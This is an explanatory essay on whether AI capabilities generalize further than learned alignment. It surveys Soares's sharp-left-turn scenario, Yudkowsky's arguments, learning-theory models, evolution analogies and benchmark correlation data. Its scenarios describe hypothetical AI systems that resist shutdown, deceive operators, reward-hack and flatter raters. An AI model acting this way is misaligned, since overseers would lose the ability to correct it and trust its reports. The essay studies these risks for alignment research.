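# A general core of capabilities versus a patchwork of learned alignment heuristics

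## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Some AI safety researchers expect that an AI system that becomes much more capable will stay competent in situations its developers never trained it for, but that its safe behaviour will fail there. They expect this because they think competence comes from one general core of problem-solving machinery, while safe behaviour is a patchwork of learned habits, each of which works only near the situations where training produced it.

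Nate Soares, writing as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrated the claim in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) with a fictional developer called OpenMind. MIRI is a nonprofit whose leaders regard human extinction as the likely result of building AI smarter than people. OpenMind trains its systems in many video games and simulations to pursue objectives that the staff describe in plain English. It also trains them to be safe. For shutdown training, the AI learns to let game characters designated as operators remove it from play. In Minecraft, it learns not to strip-mine the landscape, as practice in having little impact on its surroundings. It learns to answer moral dilemmas correctly, such as whether to poison the operator's opponent. As training in clear thinking, it learns not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely. The training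 all works, and the team decides that alignment was easy.

Then the system starts to perform well far outside its training environments. In Soares's story, the training in clear thinking still works there, but the shutdown training fails. The system now tries to avoid shutdown and deceives its operators where that helps. OpenMind did both kinds of training by similar means and with the same apparent success, so the staff could not have told from the test results which would last. The story is invented and proves nothing, but it makes the prediction specific.

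Soares uses the term "sharp left turn" for the point at which a system begins to work really well in domains far from its training and can reshape the world in the way that humans do and chimpanzees do not. He does not mean an AI that rewrites its own code. He points out that humans surpassed the other animals without understanding or controlling their own minds.

### The statements of 2022

Shortly before Soares's post, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky stated the claim in general terms. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a numbered list of reasons to expect catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least a person's broad problem-solving ability. Item 21 concludes that "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." Generalizing here means continuing to work in situations that were absent from training. In item 22, Yudkowsky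 argues that a relatively simple core explains why complicated thinking machines work at all, and why general intelligence exists rather than just many unrelated special-purpose solutions, but that alignment has no such core. His grounds are that contact with reality corrects a system's false beliefs but not its unwanted goals, and that evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans invented contraception.

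The patchwork half of the claim appears in two other items. In item 14, Yudkowsky imagines developers who use a toy environment to train an AI out of overpowering its programmers. He expects the result to be "not-particularly-coherent local patches to thought processes", which would break inside a far more intelligent system. As a comparison, item 24 describes a system that has practised so many sums that its machinery reflects the common structure of arithmetic. Its developers then train it to say, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. This training may hold for problems like those it covered, but it will very likely break on new ones.

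Yudkowsky's comparison to a false sum implies more than the word "patchwork" does, because a false sum is narrow and also contradicts the rest of the system's arithmetic. He is describing a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, which gets in the way of almost any goal the system might have. It is much less obvious that honesty towards a user, or care with medical advice, conflicts with general competence in the same way, so evidence about one kind of safe behaviour may be of little use in judging another.

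MIRI still holds this position. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) says that current training changes surface behaviour without deeply instilling the goals developers want. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), written at the company Goodfire AI, gives a new defence of the asymmetry.

Readers have interpreted the slogan in two ways. On the first reading, a model learns honesty in training, but its honesty extends to fewer situations than its skills do. On the second, the model learns the skills but, instead of honesty, learns something that looked like honesty on every example the developers checked. Developers could hope to widen a narrow honesty by training on more situations, but if the model has learned an imitation, that training might only improve the imitation.

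### Models, training and what lies inside them

Capability is what a model can do when it tries, such as proving a theorem or repairing a program. Alignment is the degree to which its aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend. A heuristic is a learned rule that gives the right answer in familiar cases without working out why it is right. For example, a model might refuse any request containing the word "poison" as a heuristic for safety. It will then turn away a worried parent who asks whether a cleaning fluid is poison, and it may help a poisoner who uses a chemical name instead.

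The claim is mostly about large language models, which are neural networks that use a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. Developers train them in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict enormous amounts of text. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes today's AI agents as drawing their knowledge and expectations from this material, which includes people's discussions of AI systems that turn on their makers. A model has therefore learned a good deal about how AIs might behave before its safety training begins.

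Post-training is the training after pretraining that shapes a model's skills and conduct. It includes fine-tuning, in which developers adjust the weights on a smaller and more selective set of examples. Some developers add a stage between pretraining and alignment fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used this stage to train models on synthetic documents about the rules the models were meant to follow.

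Much of post-training is reinforcement learning (RL). The developer gives the model a task, the model produces outputs, a grader scores them, and an algorithm changes the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Grading is easiest where a machine can check the answer. *Sharp left turn discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of Lean, a program that confirms with certainty whether a formal proof is correct. A system can therefore search for proofs and learn from the ones that pass. No such checker exists for moral philosophy or running a business. Developers mostly rely on people or other models to judge conduct, and any grader can have flaws. In reward hacking, the model exploits those flaws to score well without doing the task.

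Post-training supplies capability as well as alignment, so the two cannot be separated by training stage. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, that year's International AI Safety Report finds that improvements in capability come increasingly from post-training. Developers now often train capability and alignment with the same algorithm.

A circuit is a subset of a trained network's parts that causes a given behaviour. To establish one, researchers disable or alter those parts and check whether the behaviour changes as they predicted. A direction is a pattern across the network's internal activity that stands for a concept or disposition. The activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, *h*, and a direction is another list of the same length, *v*. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives one number, *h · v*, which measures how strongly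 the concept or disposition is present.

A regime shift is a rise in capability that lets a model do things that were impossible for the models on which developers collected their alignment data. An unfamiliar topic or language is a milder change, because the model's options stay much the same. In items 10 to 15 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky worries about the new options a regime shift brings. He argues that developers must train an AI where failure is survivable, and that an AI that cannot defeat its operators never has to seriously consider doing so. He concludes that some problems will first appear after the shift, and that others that a patch had suppressed may return.

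### Four parts that can be true or false separately

As people usually state it, the claim runs together four propositions.

1. Capabilities have a general core, a single set of internal mechanisms that produces good performance across many unrelated tasks.
2. Alignment has no such core, and good conduct comes from many separate learned patterns.
3. The difference comes from the nature of capability and alignment, and not from how much training each receives.
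4. Rising capability breaks the patchwork.

Vika, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, had already divided Soares's scenario differently, into three parts: capabilities spread to many domains, alignment techniques that used to work fail, and people are unable to step in. They treated the idea that capabilities jump suddenly or all at once as optional. Byrnes agrees on that point and would bet on a change more gradual than a single training run. Steady progress therefore would not refute the claim, though it would give developers more time to notice trouble.

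A general core of capabilities may not exist. The International AI Safety Report describes general-purpose models that excel in complex settings but fail at counting objects. If capabilities are also a patchwork, but a larger and denser one, they differ from alignment only in degree.

Alignment need not be a patchwork just because it is hard to specify. In a second 2022 post, Soares considers whether a fairly simple disposition, such as having little impact and deferring to the operators, might lead to everything else one wants. He grants that this may be an easier target than the whole of human values, but replies that even if an idea is simple, developers may still not know how to make it govern what a system does.

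Discussions most often skip the proposition that the asymmetry comes from the nature of capabilities and alignment rather than the amount of training each receives. If researchers find that skills spread widely and good conduct does not, the reason may be that developers used far more data and computing power to train skills, and more varied data. In that case, the remedy is more and better alignment training. Soares considers a related objection, that every training step teaches a model a little about how to achieve things and a little about what to aim for, so enough training on a good objective would deliver both. He answers that this assumes all of a system's gains come from training, whereas he expects many to come from elsewhere, much as modern people owe their abilities more to textbooks than to genes. To the point that capability and alignment go together in present systems, he replies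 that nothing guarantees they will stay together. Both answers are predictions about systems that learn a great deal on their own, and neither shows that an equal investment in alignment would fail today.

Finally, a patchwork could exist and never fail. It might be dense enough to cover every use people make of a system, or developers might repair it at each step. In the discussion under *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, one participant accepts that an AI forced to generalise to the position of a "god-emperor" could well go wrong, but asks why a system trained to follow instructions on year-long research tasks should disobey on similar tasks. Someone could raise this objection and still accept that the system's alignment is a patchwork, because the objection is only to the assumption that anyone must test it so severely.

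### Three tests for both halves

For both capability and alignment, researchers can ask whether scores on different tests rise together, whether different behaviours share internal mechanisms, and whether training in one area carries over to others.

To analyse the scores, researchers give many models many tests and compute the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the largest share of the differences between models. The share depends on how strongly the test scores correlate. If *k* tests are on a common scale and every pair has the same positive correlation *r*, the first component accounts for (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the variation. Ten tests with a correlation of 0.5 give 55 per cent, and ten unrelated tests give 10 per cent. A high share for mathematics, programming and law would fit a general core, but it would equally fit separate skills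 that all grow when a developer buys more computing power, as height and vocabulary both grow in children without a common mechanism. Low correlations among alignment tests are also ambiguous, because noise lowers correlations even between tests that measure the same thing. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, ask whether the many evaluations in use measure a single coherent property, alignment, or mostly a model's responses to particular situations. Correlations are a natural starting point for that question.

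Looking for shared machinery tests the mechanism more directly than comparing scores does. If disabling one circuit damages performance on two unrelated tasks, the tasks share that circuit, whether or not their scores are correlated. The finding applies only to the model and tasks that the researchers examined, and a few shared parts do not amount to a core. Shared machinery for alignment could also be fragile. A model could have one direction that controls refusal on every topic, and a user might still find it easy to switch off. MIRI argues in *The Problem* that networks have no dedicated "badness" circuits, because the machinery that would make a very capable AI dangerous is the same machinery that makes it work. If so, researchers who map a model's planning circuits will learn what it can do but may learn little about how it will behave.

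Transfer means improvement on tasks or situations that were absent from the training. It is the most direct of the three tests, because the claim is about what happens outside training, but it needs a proper comparison. Jagadeesh and colleagues mixed a small share of examples of beneficial conduct into one model's ordinary RL data, then compared it with models that had the same starting point and the same amount of RL compute. Without that control, extra training of any sort might explain a gain in honesty. They also restricted the beneficial examples to health conversations and measured conduct in other fields. Even a clean result leaves some doubt about what the model learned. Pretraining already covered nearly every subject, so the new training may have brought out a disposition that was already there. Such a result also doesn't show transfer across a regime shift, because it tests transfer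 between fields at only one level of capability.

Bad conduct can also transfer, as in emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, leads to broad bad conduct. One proposed explanation is that the training selects a persona, a character with typical traits that the model has learned to portray. This breadth is hard to explain on the patchwork view, because separate patterns should fail separately.

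### Reach, resistance and knowledge

A disposition has breadth if it shows up in many kinds of situation, and robustness if it survives pressure. It can have one without the other. A model may be polite everywhere until someone tells it to play a villain, or it may hold firm on one forbidden subject and be careless about the rest. Jagadeesh and colleagues measure the two separately. They test breadth with evaluations unlike the training data. They test robustness, which they call persistence, with prompts that push the model into a harmful role and with further training on bad medical advice.

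Byrnes traces much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists to this point. Optimists argue that an AI with a robust motive to be obedient can apply it in a very wide range of situations, including ones beyond its present skills. Pessimists question whether the motive is robust once the AI can come up with ideas, pick out the good ones and build on them without limit, so that its concepts and options keep changing. Byrnes has in mind pressure from the system's own growth, rather than from an outside source such as a hostile prompt. He concluded in January 2025 that observations of existing models could not settle the matter, because no publicly available model could develop ideas in this way to any significant degree, though he allowed that the next year's models might.

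Knowing human values is different from acting on them. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* argues that developers will soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome is good or bad and get an adequate answer, but concedes that this would not make an AI care about the outcome. Soares says in advance that success on moral questions will not reassure him. He writes that chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this gives no reason to think an enhanced chimpanzee would be readier to give up its hunger for the sake of reproductive fitness. He says that a technical understanding of intelligence, or systems that pass certain capability thresholds with no sharp left turn, could change his mind, among other things. But he cannot specify the thresholds in advance, and he admits that people who doubt him now are likely to go on doubting until it is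 too late, which makes his version of the claim hard to test. The definitions do support him on moral questions. Answering an ethics examination correctly is something a model can do when it tries, so a high mark is evidence of capability. Evidence of alignment has to come from what the model does outside examinations, especially when behaving well would mean failing at its task.

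## Why training might unify capabilities but not values

In the OpenMind story, training in clear thinking lasts but training for shutdown does not. Soares's explanation starts from what different tasks have in common. A developer might train one system to play video games, repair programs and answer questions about chemistry. The subject matter hardly overlaps, but in all three tasks the system does better if it keeps track of what it has observed, notices when a plan is failing and gives up beliefs that turn out to be false. Soares calls these instrumental lessons, lessons about how to think that help with almost any goal, and he expects very different kinds of training to teach the same ones.

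Soares also thinks that a simple logical structure underlies the lessons, and he compares it to arithmetic. If four people pool their apples and two people split the pile equally, arithmetic determines how many each gets. Someone could memorise the results for apples, then pebbles, then coins, but a person who knows the laws of arithmetic can deal with objects they have never seen. Soares describes good capabilities as an "attractor well", meaning that training moves systems toward the same way of thinking from many starting points, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl wherever it starts. He points out that natural selection arrived at general intelligence this way without understanding or foresight.

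### Ability lowers almost any loss

In the August 2026 post written at Goodfire AI, Lucius Bushnaq, who studies what goes on inside neural networks, gives a more practical account of the same pull. Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how far a model's outputs fall short of what the training rewards. Bushnaq argues that developers never fully know what they are rewarding, because labels contain mistakes, software has bugs, and a model can find strategies that nobody thought of. Training still builds general ability despite these mistakes, because general ability lowers almost any loss. If a developer means to train a model on weather data and accidentally loads the Spanish Wikipedia, the model will know less about weather than planned, but it may still become smarter. A model that cheats also has to be clever to get past a good checker.

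Values have no such margin for error, in Bushnaq's view. He imagines a model with something like human empathy that stops during training to wonder whether solving endless mathematics problems is the best thing it could be doing for the world. A model that thinks only about the problems will score slightly better, so training will favour it. Human raters may also reward agreeable answers more than sincere ones, in which case training will favour a flatterer over a sincere model. In both cases, the developers did not recognise what the right conduct would look like. They therefore selected for the wrong conduct on the very examples they looked at, so the problem is not a failure to generalise.

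These are thought experiments, and Bushnaq reports no measurements of how strong the pressures are. They also separate skills from values less cleanly than he suggests. If raters prefer confident explanations, a model they grade on history or law will learn to sound confident as well as learning the subject, and sometimes instead of learning it. This problem mostly disappears when a machine can check the work. Part of the difference he describes between skills and values therefore reflects how reliably developers can check each, and better ways of checking honesty or care would narrow it.

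### What a shared core would cost

Simple arithmetic shows why training on many tasks might push a model toward one core. We can measure everything a model has learned by the number of bits, or binary digits, needed to write it down. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks reach a low loss by compressing their data, so the length of this description is a reasonable first guide to what training will find, even though training does not literally count bits.

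A general core costs *C* bits once, plus *a* bits for each task to specify how the core applies to it. Separate heuristics have no fixed cost, but each one takes *h* bits. For *n* tasks the core needs *C* + *an* bits and the heuristics need *hn*, so the core is cheaper when

*n* > *C* / (*h* − *a*).

With the invented values *C* = 10,000, *a* = 20 and *h* = 120, the threshold is 100 tasks. For ten tasks, the heuristics take 1,200 bits and the core takes 10,200, so narrow training should produce heuristics. For 1,000 tasks, the heuristics take 120,000 bits and the core takes 30,000. The result depends heavily on how many bits the core saves per task. If *a* is 110, because every task still needs a lot of special knowledge, the threshold rises to 1,000 tasks. If *a* equals *h*, the core always takes more bits than the heuristics.

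The formula applies to any set of tasks, including honest conduct in 1,000 kinds of conversation. One rule, such as never trying to make people believe what one thinks is false, might cover all of them with a few bits of detail for each, while 1,000 separate habits would take far more bits. The rule itself might add few bits, since a model that has learned to predict human writing already has a concept of honesty. On this consideration alone, a core for conduct is as likely as a core for competence, as long as training covers enough situations.

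Research on misalignment gives some support to the idea that training can unify values too. Soligo (2025) presented work on emergent misalignment, including in models trained on incorrect medical advice. The researchers tried to confine the fault to medicine by adding good advice from other domains to the training data. This failed, and they had to penalise changes in the model's behaviour elsewhere. General misalignment was more stable than the narrow kind and reduced the training loss more efficiently, so it was apparently easier to learn. If general good conduct is also easier to learn than narrow good conduct, alignment does not have to be a patchwork of heuristics.

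### The goal as a free parameter

Even if a core of conduct takes few bits to specify, developers may not get the one they want. A model might aim to help the user, to win the rater's approval, or to appear helpful while anyone is checking. These aims are all short to state, cover every task, and lead to the same answers on most training examples, so counting bits can't show which one the model will learn.

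Soares says the attractor well determines how a capable system thinks but leaves what the system is trying to achieve as a free parameter. He sees no similarly strong pull toward the objectives that developers prefer. In the same way, better maps and faster search improve a route planner's directions to any address but have no effect on which address the driver enters.

The idea that values are a free parameter differs slightly from the idea that they are a patchwork. A system with one clear but wrong goal would fit Soares's argument, yet its behavior would still have a core. Soares gives a reason to doubt that training will find the intended values. Whether training produces a single disposition or a collection of habits is a separate question, which depends on how varied the training is and what resources each alternative requires.

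Beren Millidge disputes the claim that nothing pulls a model toward human values. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), he argues that values are fairly simple to compute and that people love to discuss them, so a model learns them with little extra training as it learns to predict text. He also argues that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about, so judgement should generalize further than skill. As evidence, he notes that reward models, which score another model's outputs during training, are often just a small network or even a single layer on top of a large language model. He also cites the many results in complexity theory showing that checking a proof takes far less work than finding one, and the fact that young children know what they want, even in new situations, well before they can get it.

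Millidge adds that a judge can be cautious. If a system is unsure whether an outcome is good, it can assume the outcome is bad and will usually do fine. An agent pursuing a difficult goal can't rely on this rule, because it has to explore. Byrnes illustrates the general idea with super-plagues, which he is against making even though he doesn't know how to make one. A person's preferences already cover things that nobody can do yet, so a model that learned those preferences would have guidance beyond its current abilities.

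But judging can be hard. Most people can see that a plague is bad, but it is much harder to tell whether a large program is free of security holes or whether an economic policy will do more good than harm. Overseers of a very capable system would face many such questions. The small size of reward models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the large model underneath already represents the meaning of the text. It does suggest that the large model has a concept of good conduct that developers can use, and that pretraining has therefore already covered most of the fixed cost *C*. But the large model has also learned what flatters people and what raters fail to notice, and a layer that rewarded those things might be just as small.

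Pretraining may give a model dispositions as well as knowledge. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites work by Ji and colleagues, who found that language models resist further training and revert to tendencies they learned in pretraining, an effect known as alignment elasticity. If that is right, later training can't set a model's goal entirely freely, because the text the model learned from first continues to influence it. *Alignment Pretraining* also argues that what people write about AI can bring about the alignment or misalignment it describes, so this influence could make a model either more or less aligned.

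### When a simpler solution beats a better one

The count of bits assumed that the core and the heuristics performed equally well. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use a result that lets a model trade accuracy against simplicity. It comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for learning systems, such as neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour. The result concerns Bayesian inference. Here one starts with a probability for every possible setting of the weights and revises those probabilities as examples arrive. After *n* examples, each solution has a score of approximately

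*nL* + *λ* log *n*,

and the solution with the lower score is more probable. *L* is the solution's average loss on an example. The number *λ*, called the local learning coefficient, measures its complexity. A simple solution has a low *λ* because many nearby settings of the weights work almost as well, like the floor of a broad valley. A complex solution needs its weights to be more exact.

The *nL* term grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the complexity term grows much more slowly. The formula can therefore favor a simpler solution for a long time, but it eventually favors the more accurate one. Suppose an accurate solution has a *λ* of 100, and a simple one has a *λ* of 20 but an average loss that is 0.01 higher. The simple solution's *nL* term is then higher by 0.01*n*, and its complexity term is lower by 80 log *n*. The comparison below uses natural logarithms and ignores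 the smaller terms in the full formula.

| Examples (*n*) | Cost of the simple solution's errors | Its saving on complexity | More probable solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 553 | Simple |
| 10,000 | 100 | 737 | Simple |
| 91,000 | 910 | 913 | Almost even |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,105 | Accurate |

The simple but slightly wrong solution wins until *n* reaches about 91,000. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that aligned behaviour will often be the complex solution. To follow a long set of principles properly, a model may have to represent many particular rules, exceptions and fine moral distinctions. A heuristic that complies on most training inputs can be much simpler. Training could find that heuristic, and perhaps keep it, even if the training data specify the right behaviour perfectly. They add that compressing a model to run on a phone, which trades some performance for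 simplicity, could make the problem worse.

The outcome depends heavily on the size of the loss gap. An average gap of 0.01 could come from an extra loss of 1 on one example in a hundred. If only one example in a thousand exposes the shortcut, the gap falls to 0.001 and the shortcut wins until about 1.1 million examples. If no examples expose it, there is no gap and the shortcut always wins. Developers can widen the gap by collecting more examples on which the shortcut and the intended value give different answers. Bushnaq's flattery example is harder to fix because the raters prefer the wrong behaviour. A model that flatters them therefore has the lower loss, and more ratings of the same kind increase its advantage.

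Like the count of bits, this formula treats skills and values the same. A shortcut in arithmetic could also beat the correct method for thousands of examples. Any asymmetry has to come from the numbers put into the formula, which people disagree about. Millidge thinks values are computationally simple, while Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect them to be complex. Both could be partly right, since human values as a whole may be complex even though a pretrained model already represents much of them.

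A better argument is that training data expose errors in reasoning more often than errors in values. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite work by Saxe and colleagues on deep linear networks, simplified networks that researchers can analyse exactly. These networks learn a pattern earlier and more robustly if it accounts for more of the variation in the data. Accurate reasoning helps with almost every task, whereas cases where honesty and flattery lead to different answers may be rare. But this is a difference in how much training each one receives, which developers could change.

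Carroll and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network used for language models, to work out a linear relationship from examples in their input. As Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe, the networks first approached a simple solution that generalised, then settled on a more complex one that had memorised the training problems. This order matches one of the theory's predictions. But the simpler solution was the one that generalised, so a preference for simplicity does not always favour bad shortcuts.

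Developers also don't train models by Bayesian inference. They use stochastic gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss on a few examples at a time. This may not find the most probable solution. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this but take the experiment as a sign that something similar happens in real training. The figure of 91,000 is still not a forecast for an actual model.

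### Errors of skill and errors of value

Bushnaq's other argument is about what happens after training has gone slightly wrong. He imagines a model that has learned, from a flaw in its data, that the answers to logarithm problems almost always begin with the digit 2. It has also learned a proper method, which it needs for the remaining digits. Later it gets a logarithm wrong while modelling a suspension bridge in a storm. It detects that the answer is inconsistent with its other knowledge, or that the bridge simulation works badly. It traces the mistake to the logarithm and recalculates without the bias toward 2. The model makes this correction without outside help because the mistake interferes with its goal of getting the simulation to work.

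He then imagines training that is meant to make a model nice but gives slightly higher scores for sycophancy (flattering people or telling them what they want to hear). The model comes to value doing things that seem nice, and also making people psychologically dependent on it when it can. It might notice that it wants people to be dependent on it, but this desire doesn't cause anything to break as the wrong logarithm did, and whether the model tries to remove it depends on what else the model wants. It could decide to drop the sycophancy, drop the niceness, or combine them into a new trait that leads to quite different behaviour. Bushnaq accepts that a model might want to have the values its trainers intended, but says that developers would first have to instil that desire well enough for it to dominate the model's decisions.

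This is the strongest reason to think that skills and values differ in nature, because more training with the same faulty ratings would not remove the difference. But real-world feedback corrects an error of skill only when the error has effects that the model can detect and that matter to its goals. A mistaken belief about the long-term effects of a law could survive for decades. The correction may also be temporary. Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that a person who realises that a belief makes no sense can discard it for good, but that the models then available could accumulate such corrections only within a single working context, unless developers trained them again. The model in Bushnaq's example would fix the bridge but might start its next task with the same hunch about the digit 2.

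People can also provide some of the feedback on values that the physical world does not. A commenter on *Will capabilities generalise more* argues that the feedback that matters is whatever a person finally looks at to judge how well the AI is doing by human standards. For example, if users become dependent on a chatbot, researchers can measure the problem and developers can change the training. This works only while people can recognise the problem and act on it. Bushnaq points out that if supervision ends or the system gets around it, any remaining mismatch between its values and human values will tend to stay.

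### The comparison with evolution

Soares relies heavily on evolution, the only real case in which an optimising process has produced general intelligence. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness (success in passing on one's genes, including through relatives), but it gave people hunger and sexual desire rather than an explicit wish for fitness. When humans became able to reason about fitness, they did not adopt it as their goal. Soares remarks that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to give up enjoying good meals and eat only as much as reproduction requires.

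Bushnaq finds the same contrast in how people treat their own instincts. A rush of adrenaline helps someone escape from a tiger but can ruin their performance in a mathematics test. People want to do well in tests, so they try to stay calm and work around this inherited reaction. They make no similar effort to bring their desires back into line with reproduction.

Quintin Pope thinks evolution is a poor analogy for AI training. According to a summary of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he argues that evolution could shape human minds only through the genome, which in turn shapes how a person learns. This method is indirect and messy, whereas developers train the whole AI system directly. If so, evolution's failure to make people want genetic fitness is weak evidence about what developers can achieve. Pope is more interested in how people acquire values during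 their lives. He told AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, that the best way to align an AI is to have it form values as much like people do as possible.

Pope also denies that human history gives a reason to expect a sudden jump in AI capabilities. As Byrnes describes Pope's argument, humans pulled ahead of other animals because they pass on ideas at a far higher rate, and language models already resemble humans in this respect. Byrnes replies that people also have to select the good ideas and keep building on them.

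Byrnes nevertheless agrees that evolution is a loose analogy, and he replaces it with a story about a demigod called Ev. 100,000 years ago, Ev designs humans to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful ability to learn and innate drives, such as a dislike of pain and a liking for sweet food. She tests her design in Africa, then leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds people taking drugs to reduce their hunger, using hormonal birth control, and satisfying their urge to explore by playing video games indoors. Ev's design corresponds to the code programmers write, and learning within a lifetime corresponds to training an AI. Ev got the behaviour she wanted in the test environment without making fitness an explicit goal, but the lack of that goal mattered more as people gained the power to change their surroundings.

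Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace have argued in essays that even evolution did reasonably well. In Byrnes's summary, their case is that humans have not died out, still have some children and may one day colonise the universe. He says that whether Ev would be satisfied depends on which goal the storyteller gives her, since several goals would have led her to the same design, but he still holds that she would be surprised.

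AI developers should be in a better position than Ev. She gave people a few crude drives, while a language model learns from court judgments, philosophy books and many accounts of how people felt about what others did to them. She also went away for 100,000 years, but developers can test a system before release and watch it afterwards. The story shows how behaviour that was good in testing could later stop serving its purpose, but it doesn't show how likely this is when the designers know about the danger and stay to supervise.

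### How much the system learns on its own

Byrnes thinks the two sides disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. If people work alongside an AI and examine each new idea, they can say what they think of the options that idea opens up. Millidge's argument works well in that setting, because the AI only has to understand people's preferences and can ask when it is unsure. Soares's argument is stronger if the AI develops ideas by itself for a long time, and Byrnes doubts that a good motive will prove robust in that case.

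Optimists could answer that people will stay involved at every step. Byrnes accepts that people used language models this way when he wrote, but he does not expect it to last, because people will eventually build systems that can make progress alone. Optimists could also answer that a well-motivated system will stay well-motivated. An AI designing a protein might use all its inventiveness on the protein and none on finding new ways to satisfy its own drives. Byrnes thinks this is neither safe by default nor hopeless, and would want to know exactly how the system learns before taking a firm view.

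The remaining option he offers optimists is for developers to do what Ev failed to do and make the intended goal explicit in the AI's mind. He thinks this might work, but the goal would have to survive repeated changes in the system's concepts and options without anyone correcting it. He leans toward pessimism. He also mentions avoiding the problem by giving AIs humanlike social and moral drives and then accepting whatever they come to want, much as each generation accepts that its children will choose their own direction.

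If Byrnes is right, how far an AI's values lag behind its skills will depend on where its new evidence comes from. A supervised AI keeps receiving cases that distinguish what people want from what only resembles it. An AI working alone also keeps learning, but almost entirely about how the world works, so its skills can improve for years while it learns nothing more about what people would want it to do.

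## Whether scores on capability and alignment tests rise together

If competence comes from one general core, a model that is unusually good at mathematics should also tend to be good at programming and law. If alignment is a patchwork, researchers should learn little from a model's honesty with users about whether it cheats on coding tasks. They can check both predictions by giving many models the same tests and seeing which scores rise together.

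The usual measure is a rank correlation. Researchers rank the models by score on each of two tests and compare the rankings. The result is 1 if the rankings match exactly, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A correlation depends only on differences between models. If every model in a sample were equally honest in every situation, honesty tests would not correlate, even though each model's honesty was perfectly general.

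### Capability scores

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measured how closely models' scores correlate across 17 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. When Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories, so a model's mathematics score predicts its coding score almost as well as it predicts another mathematics score. These figures come from Epoch AI's summary. Its notes on method list 15 benchmarks and swap the two category medians. The swap is probably a mistake, since it would mean that scores correlate more strongly between categories than within them.

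The formula for equally correlated tests gives a rough idea of how large the first principal component would be in such data. If all 17 tests correlated with each other at exactly 0.73, its share of the variation would be

(1 + 16 × 0.73) / 17 = 0.746,

or about 75 per cent. With 15 tests the answer is almost the same.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a component analysis of a different selection of benchmarks. It uses the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into a single score. The first component accounted for a smaller share of the variance, about half, which corresponds to an average correlation of a little under 0.5. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions to 0.19 for the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark. Few models have taken every test, so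 Epoch AI filled each gap with an estimate based on the five most similar models. This may make the scores look more strongly correlated than they are.

The second component was only just larger than random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating software over many steps but weaker at vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the author recognised the pattern as "Claude". The five models that scored highest on this component were all Anthropic's, and the five that scored lowest were all OpenAI's.

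Other researchers have counted different numbers of dimensions. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks, while Maimon and colleagues found eight in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) finds that two dimensions are effectively enough to describe a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, though 77 per cent of the table is empty and the scores come from a mixture of developers and outside testers. In each case, a few dimensions describe most of what dozens of tests measure. The exact number depends on which tests researchers include and which rule they use to stop counting, so these results conflict less than they seem to.

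In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) asks whether the first component is weakening. He divides models by release date and analyses each group's scores on four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and short programs.

| Release period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
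| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

For comparison, the first component of human intelligence tests usually accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance. Krakauer attributes the decline from 92 per cent to specialisation. He argues that in 2023 every laboratory was improving its models in the same way, with larger networks and more data, whereas later models differed in design and in how much they reasoned before answering.

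The figure of 64 per cent is weak evidence because it comes from only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few for a significance test. When he shuffled the scores of the seven models in the previous group, which destroys any real correlation, the first component still reached 64 per cent about one time in twenty. With four models, chance would produce such a figure more often. The fall from 92 to 80 per cent is somewhat better supported, but ceiling effects could explain part of it. Once most models answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, the remaining differences between them are small and partly accidental, so their scores stop correlating with scores on other tests even if the underlying abilities have not separated. Krakauer says that a saturated benchmark is useless for this kind of analysis.

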